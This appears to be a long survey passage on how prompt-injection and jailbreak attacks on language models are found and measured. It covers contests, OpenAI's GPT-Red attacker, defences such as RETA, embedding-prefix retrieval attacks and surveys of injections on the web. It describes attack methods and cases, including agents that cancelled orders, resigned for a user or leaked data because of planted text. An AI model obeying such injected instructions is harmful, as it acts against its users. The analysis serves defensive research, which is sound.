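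*LLMail-Inject* used GPT-5.4 to distil the successful second-phase attacks into 12 families of technique and then write 500 new injections from that description, without feedback from the targets. Of these, 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. So ideas that people had found against older models could produce new text that worked on newer ones. The paper does not report how many injections would have worked if GPT-5.4 had written them without the description, so it isn't clear how much the human ideas contributed.

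OpenAI, on the other side of the dispute, trains language models as attackers by reinforcement learning. It says this closely reflects the behaviour of adaptive people, who try strategies, learn from the outcomes and repeat what works. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), OpenAI has since reported that its newer attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded on 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

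The two positions are closer than they look. Nasr and colleagues' main example of a slow and expensive automated attack is GCG, which searches among strings by swapping tokens. A language model trained to attack writes whole sentences and can propose a pretext as easily as a person can. The strength of a search may depend on whether it proposes ideas, which a person, an algorithm or a team using both can do. It is still unclear whether trained attackers can find ideas that no person has had, and the evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues showed no sign of it.

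### Is it social engineering?

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls prompt injection a type of social engineering, which means manipulating people by deceit, as in a phishing email. In December 2025, the company compared the problem to scams and said it would probably never be fully solved (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering more than blunt commands to ignore the user.

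The email contest fits this account. The organisers used a language model to sort the texts that failed to trigger the email tool. It judged that 17% of these texts in the first phase, and 43% in the second phase, which had stronger defences, were addressed to a human reader but possibly meant for the assistant. In the arena, by contrast, emotional appeals had the lowest success rate of the 27 strategies, at 1.6%, though contestants seldom tried them. The arena's organisers had asked for the providers' filters to be switched off, so contestants gained less by making an injection look like ordinary mail. Attackers may write like con artists mainly because filters now catch cruder texts.

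The Decoder calls the comparison with scams misleading. At least one difference matters for modelling the attack as a search. An attacker who can run the same model can rehearse a thousand times on an exact copy of the victim and use the same text on every copy at once, while a con artist can do neither. The comparison therefore describes the attack texts better than the process of finding them.

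### How contests differ from crime

Prizes determine what people search for. Nasr and colleagues rewarded short texts, and *LLMail-Inject* gave more points to teams that were among the first to solve a combination or solved one that few others could. A criminal has no reason to shorten a text that works, and would rather return to an easy target than move on to a hard one. A real theft could also bring in far more than a share of the arena's $40,000 prize fund, which would justify a much longer search.

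Contestants also had information that criminals would have to find out for themselves. In the arena they saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on the vulnerability of agents to a single injection, but that is too strong, because the contest lasted only about three weeks and most attempts came from a few dozen people. A group with more time, or one that could send several messages and adapt each to the agent's response, might do better.

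Contestants in these competitions risked nothing by failing. An operator could not close an account, report a contestant or change the defence after a suspicious email, so people could try wild ideas and resend texts as often as they liked. The success rates are no evidence of how attackers would behave if a failed attempt could end the search.

Newer contests are meant to be more realistic. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated its arena several times, most recently in August 2026, and has set up a three-week bounty for injections against production agents, which run inside software that companies ship.

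## Measurements over time: targets that change

Contest organisers usually keep a target unchanged while people attack it, but the operator of a deployed assistant may change it at any time, sometimes without notice. A search that takes weeks may therefore span more than one version of the target.

### Why a text stops working

Suppose a planted calendar entry gets the assistant to email the stranger on Monday, but the same entry fails on Tuesday. The attacker can't tell why from one failure. The target may not have changed, since an entry that works half the time can succeed one day and fail the next. The operator may have updated the assistant for a reason unrelated to the attack, such as to reduce running costs, and the new version happens to respond differently. Or the operator may have noticed Monday's email and blocked similar entries.

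Resending the text helps separate random variation from a real change in the target. If the text used to work half the time, seven failures in a row would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If it used to work one time in ten, it would take 44 failures in a row to reach the same 1% threshold.

An attacker can tell a targeted patch from a general update by trying an unrelated injection that the operator has never seen. A patch aimed at the original injection should not affect the unrelated one, while a new model would probably change the success rates of both. However, the test shows the operator an injection that the attacker was keeping in reserve.

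After a random failure, it makes sense for the attacker to send the same text again, but after a patch the attacker needs a different one. After a general update, it can be worth retrying texts that used to fail, because a new version may be weaker than the old one.

### A race between the search and the patch

A small model shows what patching does to a search. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $s=0.02$, and that after each failure there is a probability $q=0.01$ that the operator makes a patch that ends the search. Each attempt then ends the search with a success (probability $s$), ends it with a patch (probability $(1-s)q$), or lets it continue. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the patch is

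$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)q}=\frac{0.02}{0.02+0.0098}\approx 67\%.$$

The same attacker would be certain to succeed eventually against a target that never changed. Patching protects hard targets much more than easy ones. At the same rate of patching, an attacker with a 20% chance per attempt succeeds before the patch 96% of the time, and one with a 0.1% chance does so 9% of the time.

If the operator is as likely to patch after a success as after a failure, a working attack lasts 100 attempts on average. An attacker who finds one should therefore use it soon.

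This model assumes that no injection works after the patch. Suppose instead that the patch blocks only the text the attacker has found, and that new texts still work 2% of the time. The attacker then needs 50 attempts on average to find a replacement and can use it for about 100 attempts, so they have a working injection about two-thirds of the time. To keep the attacker out, the operator has to lower the success rate of texts that nobody has tried yet.

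The attacker's best pace depends on why the operator updates the target. If the operator updates once a month for unrelated reasons, an attacker who makes ten times as many attempts a month faces a tenth of the risk of an update per attempt. With $q=0.001$, the chance of succeeding before an update rises to 95%. If the operator patches in response to failed attempts, speed doesn't help, because every failure carries the same risk of triggering a patch, and the attacker does better to practise on a copy of the target.

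### Forgetting old results

An attacker who learns from past attempts has to decide how long to trust the results. Suppose one technique worked 20 times in 100 attempts before a patch and never works afterwards, while another works 5% of the time. An attacker who averages over the whole record will make 300 more attempts with the first technique before its average falls to 5%. An attacker who counts only the last 50 attempts will switch after about 40. But using fewer attempts also makes the attacker more likely to abandon a technique that still works, since the 5% technique fails 50 times in a row about 8% of the time.

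Mathematicians study this trade-off with the *multi-armed bandit*, a model of someone who chooses repeatedly among options with unknown rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Stochastic Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, let the average rewards change over time but limited the total change. If $\mu_{k,t}$ is the average reward of option $k$ at attempt $t$, the limit is

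$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_k\left|\mu_{k,t+1}-\mu_{k,t}\right|\leq V.$$

They compared the searcher with someone who always knows the best option at that moment. With $K$ options and $T$ attempts, the searcher's shortfall grows at least in proportion to $(KV)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. A simple method comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit by discarding everything it has learned at regular intervals and starting again. The interval is about

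$$(K\log K)^{1/3}\left(\frac{T}{V}\right)^{2/3}$$

attempts. Suppose the attacker has ten techniques and 10,000 attempts, and that two patches each cut the success rate of the best technique from 50% to zero, so that $V=1$. The attacker should start again about every 1,300 attempts. If the total change were eight times as large, the interval would be a quarter as long.

No published work seems to apply this theory to prompt injection, and the fit would be imperfect. The theory assumes that changes are fixed in advance, but when an operator patches in response to attacks, a technique stops working sooner the more the attacker uses it. The theory also counts total rewards, whereas many attackers need only one success. Finally, it assumes a fixed list of options, but an attacker's search can produce new texts at any time.

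### Successive GPT versions in 2023 and 2024

The first repeated measurements were of jailbreaks of OpenAI's models. In *All in How You Ask for It*, Takemoto (2024) tested versions of GPT-3.5 from March, June and November 2023 on 390 forbidden questions. For each question, Takemoto tried 24 prompts that people had written by hand and shared online, and counted a success if any worked. The success rate fell from 77.2% in March to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. Takemoto also tested an automatic method, which has the target model reword the question up to 25 times until it answers. This succeeded on more than 80% of questions with all three versions.

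OpenAI may have been blocking known prompts, but other causes could explain part of the decline. People share prompts that work on the current model, so almost any later change to the model is likely to make those prompts less effective. The 51.3% figure also overstates how well the fixed prompts worked by November. Sending each question 25 times without a added prompt got an answer to 34.4% of them, because the set includes requests for stock tips and legal opinions, which the model often answered anyway.

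Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, repeated their tests every two weeks, including before and after a model update. On 16 February 2024, OpenAI switched the general name for GPT-3.5 from the June 2023 version to one from January 2024. After that, handwritten prompts and most methods that disguise the request, for instance by encoding it, became much less effective. Three methods that search for a prompt, GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP, stayed fairly stable. On GPT-4, whose name kept pointing to the same version, only two methods declined, and only slightly.

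The success rates on GPT-3.5 also changed slightly after the switch, with no announced change to the model. Chu and colleagues suspect further small updates, but random variation in the replies, or in GPT-4's judgments of them, could produce the same pattern.

Newer versions were not always harder to jailbreak. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023, later extended to newer models) tested GPTFuzz, PAIR and TAP against successive GPT versions. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 refused more jailbreaks than the versions immediately before and after it. Among the GPT-4 versions, the one from January 2024 was the most resistant, but the next one, from April, was the least resistant to GPTFuzz.

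The November version of GPT-3.5 was also much worse at ordinary tasks. When Liu and colleagues asked it whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative, it was right 19% of the time, compared with 87% and 74% for the other two versions. It often ignored the required answer format. Liu and colleagues suspect that new safety systems caused both changes. If so, an attacker who sees the answers to harmless questions change cannot rule out that the update was meant to prevent misuse.

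### Four generations of Gemma

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) covers four generations of Gemma, a family of open models from Google. Mitra ran a new jailbreak search against each generation and then replayed the results on the others.

The search method, MAP-Elites, is designed to find a variety of attacks. It keeps a grid of 288 cells, one for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm, and stores the best text found for each cell. New candidates are variations on the stored texts, and a judge model scores the replies. Mitra ran the search three times per model and counted the share of stored texts that got a harmful answer. This share reflects how many kinds of attack work, but it doesn't measure how hard it is to find one.

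| Model | Parameters | Plain requests | Texts from a new search | Replies that weren't refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 7 billion | 5.2% | 21.3% | 59.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 5.2% | 19.0% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 11.3% | 33.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 4.6% | 12.3% | 33.9% |

The success rate rose with Gemma 3 and fell to its lowest level with Gemma 4. Every run on Gemma 3 had a higher rate than every run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. With three runs per model, the smallest possible p-value on the test Mitra used is 0.10, so this pattern can't reach statistical significance. Mitra claimed significance in the first version of the paper but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the calculation.

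The first version also counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, including harmless ones, which gave the higher rates in the last column. Even the stricter count depends on the judge. A larger model gave the same label to only 34 of 46 replies that the judge had labelled harmful.

Mitra suggests that Gemma 3 became weaker because it was the first generation to handle images as well as text, which required a new architecture. But Gemma 4 also handles images. Other training changes or the newer models' larger size could explain the differences equally well.

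Texts found for one generation rarely worked on another. The *transfer matrix* lists how often each generation's texts worked on every other generation, and its success rates range from 1.4% to 7.9%. Texts from Gemma 3 worked on Gemma 4 in 2.4% of cases. Since 33.7% of those texts had worked on Gemma 3, at most about one in 14 of the working texts also worked on Gemma 4. Texts from earlier generations also did worse than plain requests on Gemma 3 (4.5% to 6.7%) and Gemma 4 (1.4% to 2.8%). That comparison is rough, because many of these texts had failed on their original target too.

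The kinds of request that worked also changed. For cybercrime, 83.3% of the stored texts succeeded on Gemma 3 and 1.9% on Gemma 4, while for misinformation the rates were 79.6% and 52.8%. An attacker who had learned on Gemma 3 to concentrate on cybercrime would have failed on nearly every attempt against Gemma 4. In the bandit model, this attacker would do better to discard the old results.

### Training the target against its attacker

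Developers can also train a target on attacks from a model that keeps searching for new ones. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using a trained attacker to find and fix weaknesses in the company's browser agent. In July 2026, OpenAI announced a much larger effort, an attacker model called GPT-Red. The blog post *GPT‑Red* (OpenAI, 2026) gave the main results, and a technical paper of the same name (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explained the training.

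GPT-Red learned through *self-play*, in which attacker and defender train at the same time. Each round has five steps.

1. The training software picks a task for the defender, a harmful goal, and one place where the attacker may write, such as the body of an email.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it. After each try, it may see everything the defender did, the probabilities of its tokens and grades from judge models.
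3. GPT-Red submits a final version. It gets no reward if the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing text that a real outsider could not reach.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward for reaching the harmful goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

In a smaller version of this experiment, GPT-Red's predecessor repeatedly found an approach that worked, succeeded less often as the defender learned to resist it, and found another. Defenders that trained against a learning attacker became robust faster and ended up more robust than those that trained against one with fixed weights.

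An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders at once, including some that were robust to different kinds of attack. In a test of an early version on nine defenders, attacks found for one defender did not always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to target each model's own weaknesses.

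They also measured how much feedback helps an attacker that doesn't learn between cases. On tasks where a message had to override a higher-priority instruction, they had a model either try attacks in sequence, reading the results as it went, or make the same number of independent attempts. The sequential attempts succeeded more often, especially when the model had many attempts. Franco's study of tree search lacked this like-for-like comparison, which favours refinement.

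GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning used to train OpenAI's recent production models. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally.

### Tests of GPT-Red as an attacker

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from Gray Swan's arena, which GPT-Red had not trained on. OpenAI reported success rates of 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for people in this test. In the original contest, the crowd broke even the most resistant model in 35% of scenarios, so the 13% is probably an average over individual human attacks rather than the share of scenarios that somebody in the crowd could break. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote one attack without access to the target. When it could query the target, it did much better, though not as well as GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find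 kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

The next test used a live system that was not built for the experiment. An AI agent from the company Andon Labs runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red was given a description of the agent and a simulated copy to practise on, and could see which tools the copy used. It then attacked the real agent. The attack cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, made the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. It included false metadata that made the message appear to come from an administrator. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were under test when the blog post appeared.

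The vending machine shows that practice on a copy can carry over to a production system. But this is evidence from a single agent, and the copy closely resembled the original. An outsider would first have to build a copy.

In a third test, GPT-Red tried to make a coding agent, Codex CLI running on GPT-5.4 mini, leak private data in ten scenarios. The attacker could move between the scenarios and apply what it learned in one to the next. Over three runs each, GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about equally well on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red succeeded in harder ones. GPT-Red also used fewer tokens for the same number of successes.

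### What the training did to GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red to train every production model since GPT-5.2, according to Wallace and colleagues, or since GPT-5.3, according to the blog post. The final version of GPT-Red finished training before it generated the attacks for GPT-5.6, so the two models were not trained against each other.

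For example, an early version of GPT-Red found that the target would treat text resembling its private reasoning as its own. Attacks using such text succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the version that OpenAI features in the blog post.

The other results for GPT-5.6 depend heavily on how closely the test resembles the training.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Share of attacks that succeeded |
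|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections (on Sol) | 0.05% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red on the arena's scenarios | under 4% |
| Attacks and tasks held out from training | 11% to nearly 50% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 arena, replayed | 0% |

The held-out tests in the third row include the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, since OpenAI trained the model only on the weaker half. They also include whole sets of tasks absent from training, and all tasks in which an agent works on software. Some failures on these tests may be scoring errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from a perfect score. But a model that fails one time in 2,000 on familiar attacks can fail far more often on harder or less familiar ones.

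OpenAI reports that the training did not reduce GPT-5.6's general abilities or make it refuse more legitimate requests. The arena tests left out the filters and monitoring that surround a production model, so a real attacker would probably succeed less often.

### RETA: attacking first, defending afterwards

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents RETA, a smaller defence that trains the attacker and defender one after the other. An attacker model first trains against a fixed, undefended copy of the target, and the researchers store every injection that works. The defender then trains on these injections, learning to reason before each tool call about whether the call follows from the user's request.

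How well such a defence works depends on how varied the stored attacks are. In a pilot, He et al. trained Qwen3-4B on injections from RL-Hammer, most of which followed two templates. After training, the success rate of one kind of injection left out of the training data rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Evolutionary search still succeeded in 40.0% of cases.

RETA therefore gives its attacker a larger reward for new strategies. A language model summarises the strategy behind each injection, and the software compares the summary with a dictionary of strategies already found. The reward is larger when the dictionary accounts for less of the summary. Over five phases of training, the success rate of an unseen attack fell from 50% to 20% with this reward and rose from 20% to 25% without it. The final rates differ by only five points, so the evidence for the reward is modest.

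He and colleagues then ran six adaptive attack methods on 40 AgentDojo cases for each of two small models. On Qwen3-4B, the attacks succeeded 2.92% of the time on average against RETA, compared with 12.5% against Meta-SecAlign and 32.1% without a defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 3.75%, 5.00% and 14.2%. Out of 240 attempts per defence on each model, RETA had 23 fewer successful attacks than Meta-SecAlign on Qwen3-4B and only three fewer on Llama-3.1-8B.

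These attacks were probably weak. He and colleagues chose cases on which the undefended models were already vulnerable, yet even their evolutionary search succeeded on only 57.5% of them against undefended Qwen3-4B. The search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded more often than this on every model they tested without an added defence. RETA might therefore do worse against a stronger search.

Under adaptive attack, Qwen3-4B completed fewer of the users' tasks with RETA (55.8%) than with Meta-SecAlign (69.2%). Without an attack, it completed 60.8% with RETA, close to the 61.9% it completed with no defence. In some of the remaining failures, the model correctly identified the injected request as untrustworthy but still carried it out.

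### Does a lower success rate mean a more robust target?

The success rate of the attacker used in training can fall for several reasons, and one is that the target has learned to resist only the attacks that attacker uses most. Suppose there are five ways to attack a target, each with a 60% chance of success, and the attacker uses two of them for 90% of its attempts. If the target learns to resist those two completely, the attacker's success rate falls from 60% to 6%. A new attacker that uses only the other three will still succeed 60% of the time.

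The reward for variety in RETA and the many defenders in GPT-Red's training are both meant to prevent this. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half the attacks in each of the held-out tests, including the coding tasks, so it probably learned more than a list of known texts. But most of the tests used attacks by GPT-Red, and a new attacker might use different kinds of attacks that GPT-5.6 had not trained on.

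Replaying old human attacks is an even weaker test. Old texts succeeded on Gemma 3 less than 7% of the time, while about a third of the texts from a new search worked. GPT-5.6's perfect score on the attacks from the 2025 arena shows that those attacks no longer work, but it is little evidence of what the same people would find if they could attack the new model.

A stricter test is to train a new attacker against the finished model and give it a way to learn even if its first attempts all fail. Yin, Jin and colleagues did this by training attackers on easier models first, then on Luna and Terra, two other models in the GPT-5.6 series. Without that preparation, their attackers never succeeded, which shows that an attacker's failure to learn can easily be mistaken for robustness in the target. OpenAI may have trained these models differently from Sol, so the results don't contradict its figures.

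## Live systems: attackers who cannot see the result

In most of the tests so far, the attacker learned at least whether an attempt had failed. Someone who plants an injection in an email or a web page often learns nothing. If the greeting to the stranger never arrives, the user may not have asked the assistant about the event, the assistant may have read the entry and ignored it or warned the user, or a filter may have removed the text first. The attacker can't tell these cases apart, and doesn't know what the user asked or what the system prompt contained.

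### How little a missing reply reveals

Suppose an attacker thinks a text is equally likely to be good or useless, where a good text works half the time when an assistant reads it. Watching the text fail once would lower the chance that it is good from 50% to 33%. If the attacker can't watch, and there is only a 10% chance that any assistant reads the text, hearing nothing lowers the chance only to 49%. On average, a watched attempt gives 0.31 bits of information about whether the text is good, and an unwatched one gives about 0.025 bits. The stopping rules for blind search count failures, so they are of little use to an attacker who can't tell whether the text failed or was never read.

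Feedback can also come late. The assistant may not read a planted email until the user next asks about the inbox, and by then the operator may have changed the model.

Some injections are designed to produce a signal that their writer can see. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports 598 texts on 18 sites that tell a visiting AI agent to contact an outside address or reveal itself in some other way. The site owners mostly want to detect bots, but an attacker could use the same kind of signal. The attacker would receive it only when an injection succeeded, so it is a sparse reward, and the operator can look for the same unusual traffic.

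An attacker who sees no replies can also compensate by making many attempts at once. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, found a scam advertisement with 24 injection attempts on one page. The attempts were hidden and disguised in different ways, but all aimed to make an automated ad reviewer approve the page. If each had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would work 38% of the time. They were probably far from independent, because they all made much the same request. A scanner could also detect the page by recognising just one of them. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed ad reviewer.

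### Practising on a copy

An attacker who gets no replies can search on a surrogate and send only the resulting text to the real target, perhaps once. GPT-Red did this when it moved from a simulated vending machine to the live one. The thousands of attempts on the surrogate never appear in the target's records, but the live attempt succeeds only if the text transfers to the target.

If anyone can sign up for a product, an attacker can open an account, fill its inbox with invented emails and watch what the agent does. This test account runs the same model as the victim's account and differs mainly in the user's data, settings and requests. An attacker targeting a company's in-house assistant may have to guess the model, the tools and the system prompt.

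The attacker's copy of the system also has to present the planted text in the same format as the live system. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize web pages that contained injections. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when they received only the page's plain text, in 1.1% when they received its HTML code, and in 0.2% when they received the server's raw response. Converting a page to plain text removes the clues that a passage was invisible to human readers. Some of the gap arose because long inputs made models fail altogether. But a compact outline of the page caused few such failures, and models given the outline still followed the injection in only 1.1% of runs.

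Developers can practise attacks under much better conditions than outsiders can. In December 2025, OpenAI described how it tests the agent in its Atlas browser. Like the later GPT-Red, the attacker model tries each draft on a simulated copy of the agent and revises it before choosing a final version. After each try, the simulator returns the agent's actions and full private reasoning. OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning because signals of success are rare and arrive late in long tasks.

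The reasoning is valuable because it can show that an attack nearly worked. If the agent considered following the injection and then decided against it, the attacker model can see which objection to overcome. OpenAI does not show users this reasoning, so an outsider who watches the agent on their own account sees only that it carried on with the user's task. OpenAI says that having this access makes the company more likely to find attacks before outsiders do.

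In one attack that OpenAI found, a planted email contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent resigned on the user's behalf instead. OpenAI says the attacker model also found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It did not publish success rates with and without the private reasoning, so the size of its advantage over outsiders is unknown.

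### Getting the text in front of the model

Most of the searches described so far start with the injection already in the model's context. But an assistant with access to thousands of emails searches for the few that seem relevant and reads only those. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) studies this retrieval step, which most models of the attack leave out.

Many assistants search with an embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, and retrieve the documents closest to the user's query $q$. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, the assistant retrieved five documents, so an injection had to be more similar to the query than all but four of the genuine documents. Across 11 public collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, an ordinary injection never got into the top five.

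Chang and colleagues then added a short prefix $x$ to the attack text $a$. The prefix serves only to get the text retrieved. They searched for the prefix that maximises

$$f(x)=\text{sim}\big(E(q),\,E(x\,\|\,a)\big),$$

where $E$ is the embedding model, $x\,\|\,a$ is the prefix followed by the attack text, and sim is the cosine similarity, which ranges from $-1$ to 1. The search began with every token equally likely at each of ten positions. In each of 30 rounds, it drew 5,000 prefixes, measured their similarity to the query and made the tokens in the best fifth more likely. This took 150,000 measurements and cost as little as 21 cents per query. With ten tokens or fewer, the injection got into the top five for nearly every query on most of the collections. The two hardest needed about 15 tokens to exceed 80%.

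Finding text that will be retrieved is easier than finding text the model will obey, because every candidate gets an exact similarity score. An attacker can rank two prefixes that both fail, whereas two refusals from a model look the same. The search landscape also seems fairly smooth. Chang and colleagues prove that if each token contributes separately to the similarity, the number of measurements needed grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Real embedding models don't work exactly like this, but for several of them, text with the ten tokens scattered through it at random still ranked in the top five for over 80% of queries. For OpenAI's embedding model, the figure fell to 6%, although optimising the tokens for their final positions can recover some of that loss.

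The attacker can do all this without contacting the victim, but has to guess three things.

- The attacker can't see the genuine documents, and so doesn't know what similarity is high enough. In the largest collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity of 0.75 for queries where the attack worked and 0.82 where it failed.
- The attacker has to anticipate the query. Rewording it lowered the success rate by less than 10% on most collections, and optimising for several wordings at once made up the loss. But a stranger may not even know the topic, which the rewording test doesn't cover.
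- The attacker has to pick the right embedding model. Prefixes built on the smallest Qwen model worked for only 10% of queries on OpenAI's, whereas prefixes built on OpenAI's worked for 74% on average across the models tested.

After retrieval, the model still has to obey. For a single attempt,

$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{retrieved})\times P(\text{obeyed}\mid\text{retrieved}).$$

If a model follows an injected text 80% of the time when the text is retrieved, but the attacker's poor guess about the embedding model means it is retrieved only 10% of the time, the attack succeeds only 8% of the time.

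To test both steps together, Chang and colleagues planted one email in a real employee's archive and asked assistants built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ten ordinary questions about it. With their strongest method, the assistants almost always retrieved the email, even though they often reworded the question before searching. The success rate of the whole attack still ranged from about 2% to 98%, depending on what the email asked for and how the system was built. GPT-4o readily sent a phishing link to every contact. It almost never ran the planted code as a single agent, but did so in 80% of trials when several agents shared the work. Chang and colleagues suspect that the agent that runs code accepts instructions from another agent without seeing the email they came from.

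These figures come from ten questions, each repeated five times, and from older models. Newer models have had more training against injections and would probably follow them less often. Chang and colleagues tested only embedding-based search. Many systems combine it with keyword search or use a second model to reorder the results, which could push the planted text down the list. Retrieval is no obstacle in other systems, such as an assistant that looks up a calendar event by its date and reads whatever the entry contains.

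### Published success rates by number of attempts

Developers sometimes publish success rates by number of attempts in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. The table gives results for four of Anthropic's Claude models. The last column is calculated from the one-attempt rate and shows the highest rate possible if every attempt were equally likely to succeed.

| Model and test | One attempt | More attempts | Limit for blind attempts |
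|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's test | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10; 63% after 100 | 38%; 99% |
| Opus 4.6, agent operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's newer test | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's newer test | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3.0% |

The November 2025 figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the February 2026 figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, a technology news site. With safeguards on, attacks on the screen-operating version of Opus 4.6 still succeeded 57.1% of the time after 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

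The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives the results after 15 attempts for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which came out in July 2026. TechFeed, a Japanese news aggregator, gives the rates for one attempt and describes the newer test as 28 scenarios with 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. That test replaced one on which Claude models had nearly reached the best possible score, so the 63% for Opus 4.5 and the 2.0% for Opus 5 can't be compared directly.

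All the measured rates are below the limit for blind attempts, so they don't show that later attempts were better than the first. This is expected, because the attacks were fixed and couldn't be adapted to the target's replies. In *BrowseSafe++*, where the attacker could revise the text after each failure, the rates for most agents exceeded the limit. The 2.0% for Opus 5 is therefore a poor forecast of what an attacker who practises on Opus 5 itself could achieve.

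Results also depend on the agent's environment and the attacker. In a later VentureBeat report, single attempts on Opus 4.8 in a coding environment succeeded 7.03% of the time, or 2.09% with safeguards. None of 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 had succeeded, but the attacks on Opus 4.8 came from a tool that adapts to its target, so the newer model is not necessarily weaker.

Anthropic reported no successful attacks on browser agents using Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios represent the situations real users face, the true share of vulnerable scenarios is below about 2.3% with 95% confidence. This bound holds only for attackers no better than those in the test.

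The meaning of a low success rate also depends on how attempts were counted. Anthropic reports on its page about browser agents that 1.4% of individual attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, where the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. If each attack independently had a 1.4% chance of success, the attacker would succeed at least once in about 76% of environments. If the successes were concentrated in a few environments, the attacker would fail in nearly all the others.

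When an attacker plants a text and can't revise it, the success rate of a single attempt multiplied by the number of agents that read the text matters most. If 10,000 agents read a page and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, about 20 will obey, even if the attacker gets no feedback.

### Injections found on the public web

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. After checking the matches, they confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. Searching two services that index internet servers brought the total to 15,387 injections. Nearly all tell the model to drop its current task and do something else.

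These texts are mostly templates. Khodayari and colleagues sorted them into 363 groups of nearly identical texts, and 54 of the groups covered 95% of the injections. More than half were meant to disrupt the AI system, for example by making it produce nonsense. Around a quarter were meant to protect the site's content or personal data from AI systems. Only 13 were meant to steal information.

Many people who wrote these injections seem not to have tested whether their texts reach a model. About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends before the page, so they never reach an agent that receives only the page's text. A site owner who wants to annoy data collectors has little to gain from a long search for a better injection.

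A 2026 Google survey of the same archive had similar findings. Its researchers searched for known phrases, had Gemini classify the matches and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to promote businesses and messages that turn AI agents away. The few attempts to steal data were crude, and they saw no significant use of the advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so the initial number may have been very small.

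Unit 42 found more determined attackers in its own data, including some who wanted agents to send money or buy goods. It counted 22 ways of hiding or wording an injection, but 85% of the wording it classified relied on social engineering, such as claims of special authority. Hiding the same request in many ways takes effort, but it isn't evidence that anyone improved the text by testing it on a model.

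*BrowseSafe++* tests this more directly. Most of its injections came from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They rarely worked when replayed unchanged, but succeeded far more often after being revised with feedback from the agents. If the attackers had already optimised their texts against similar agents, revision should have helped much less. However, some of the texts may have worked on older models, and the researchers had rewritten the surrounding pages to protect privacy.

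### What the surveys can miss

Searching for known phrases finds templates more easily than anything else, and would miss an optimised text that avoids the stock wording. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes a parallel survey by the security firm Forcepoint, which also looked for known phrases, so the surveys' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *BrowseSafe++* also used a language model to flag suspicious pages, which can catch unfamiliar wording, but only if the model classifies it as an attack.

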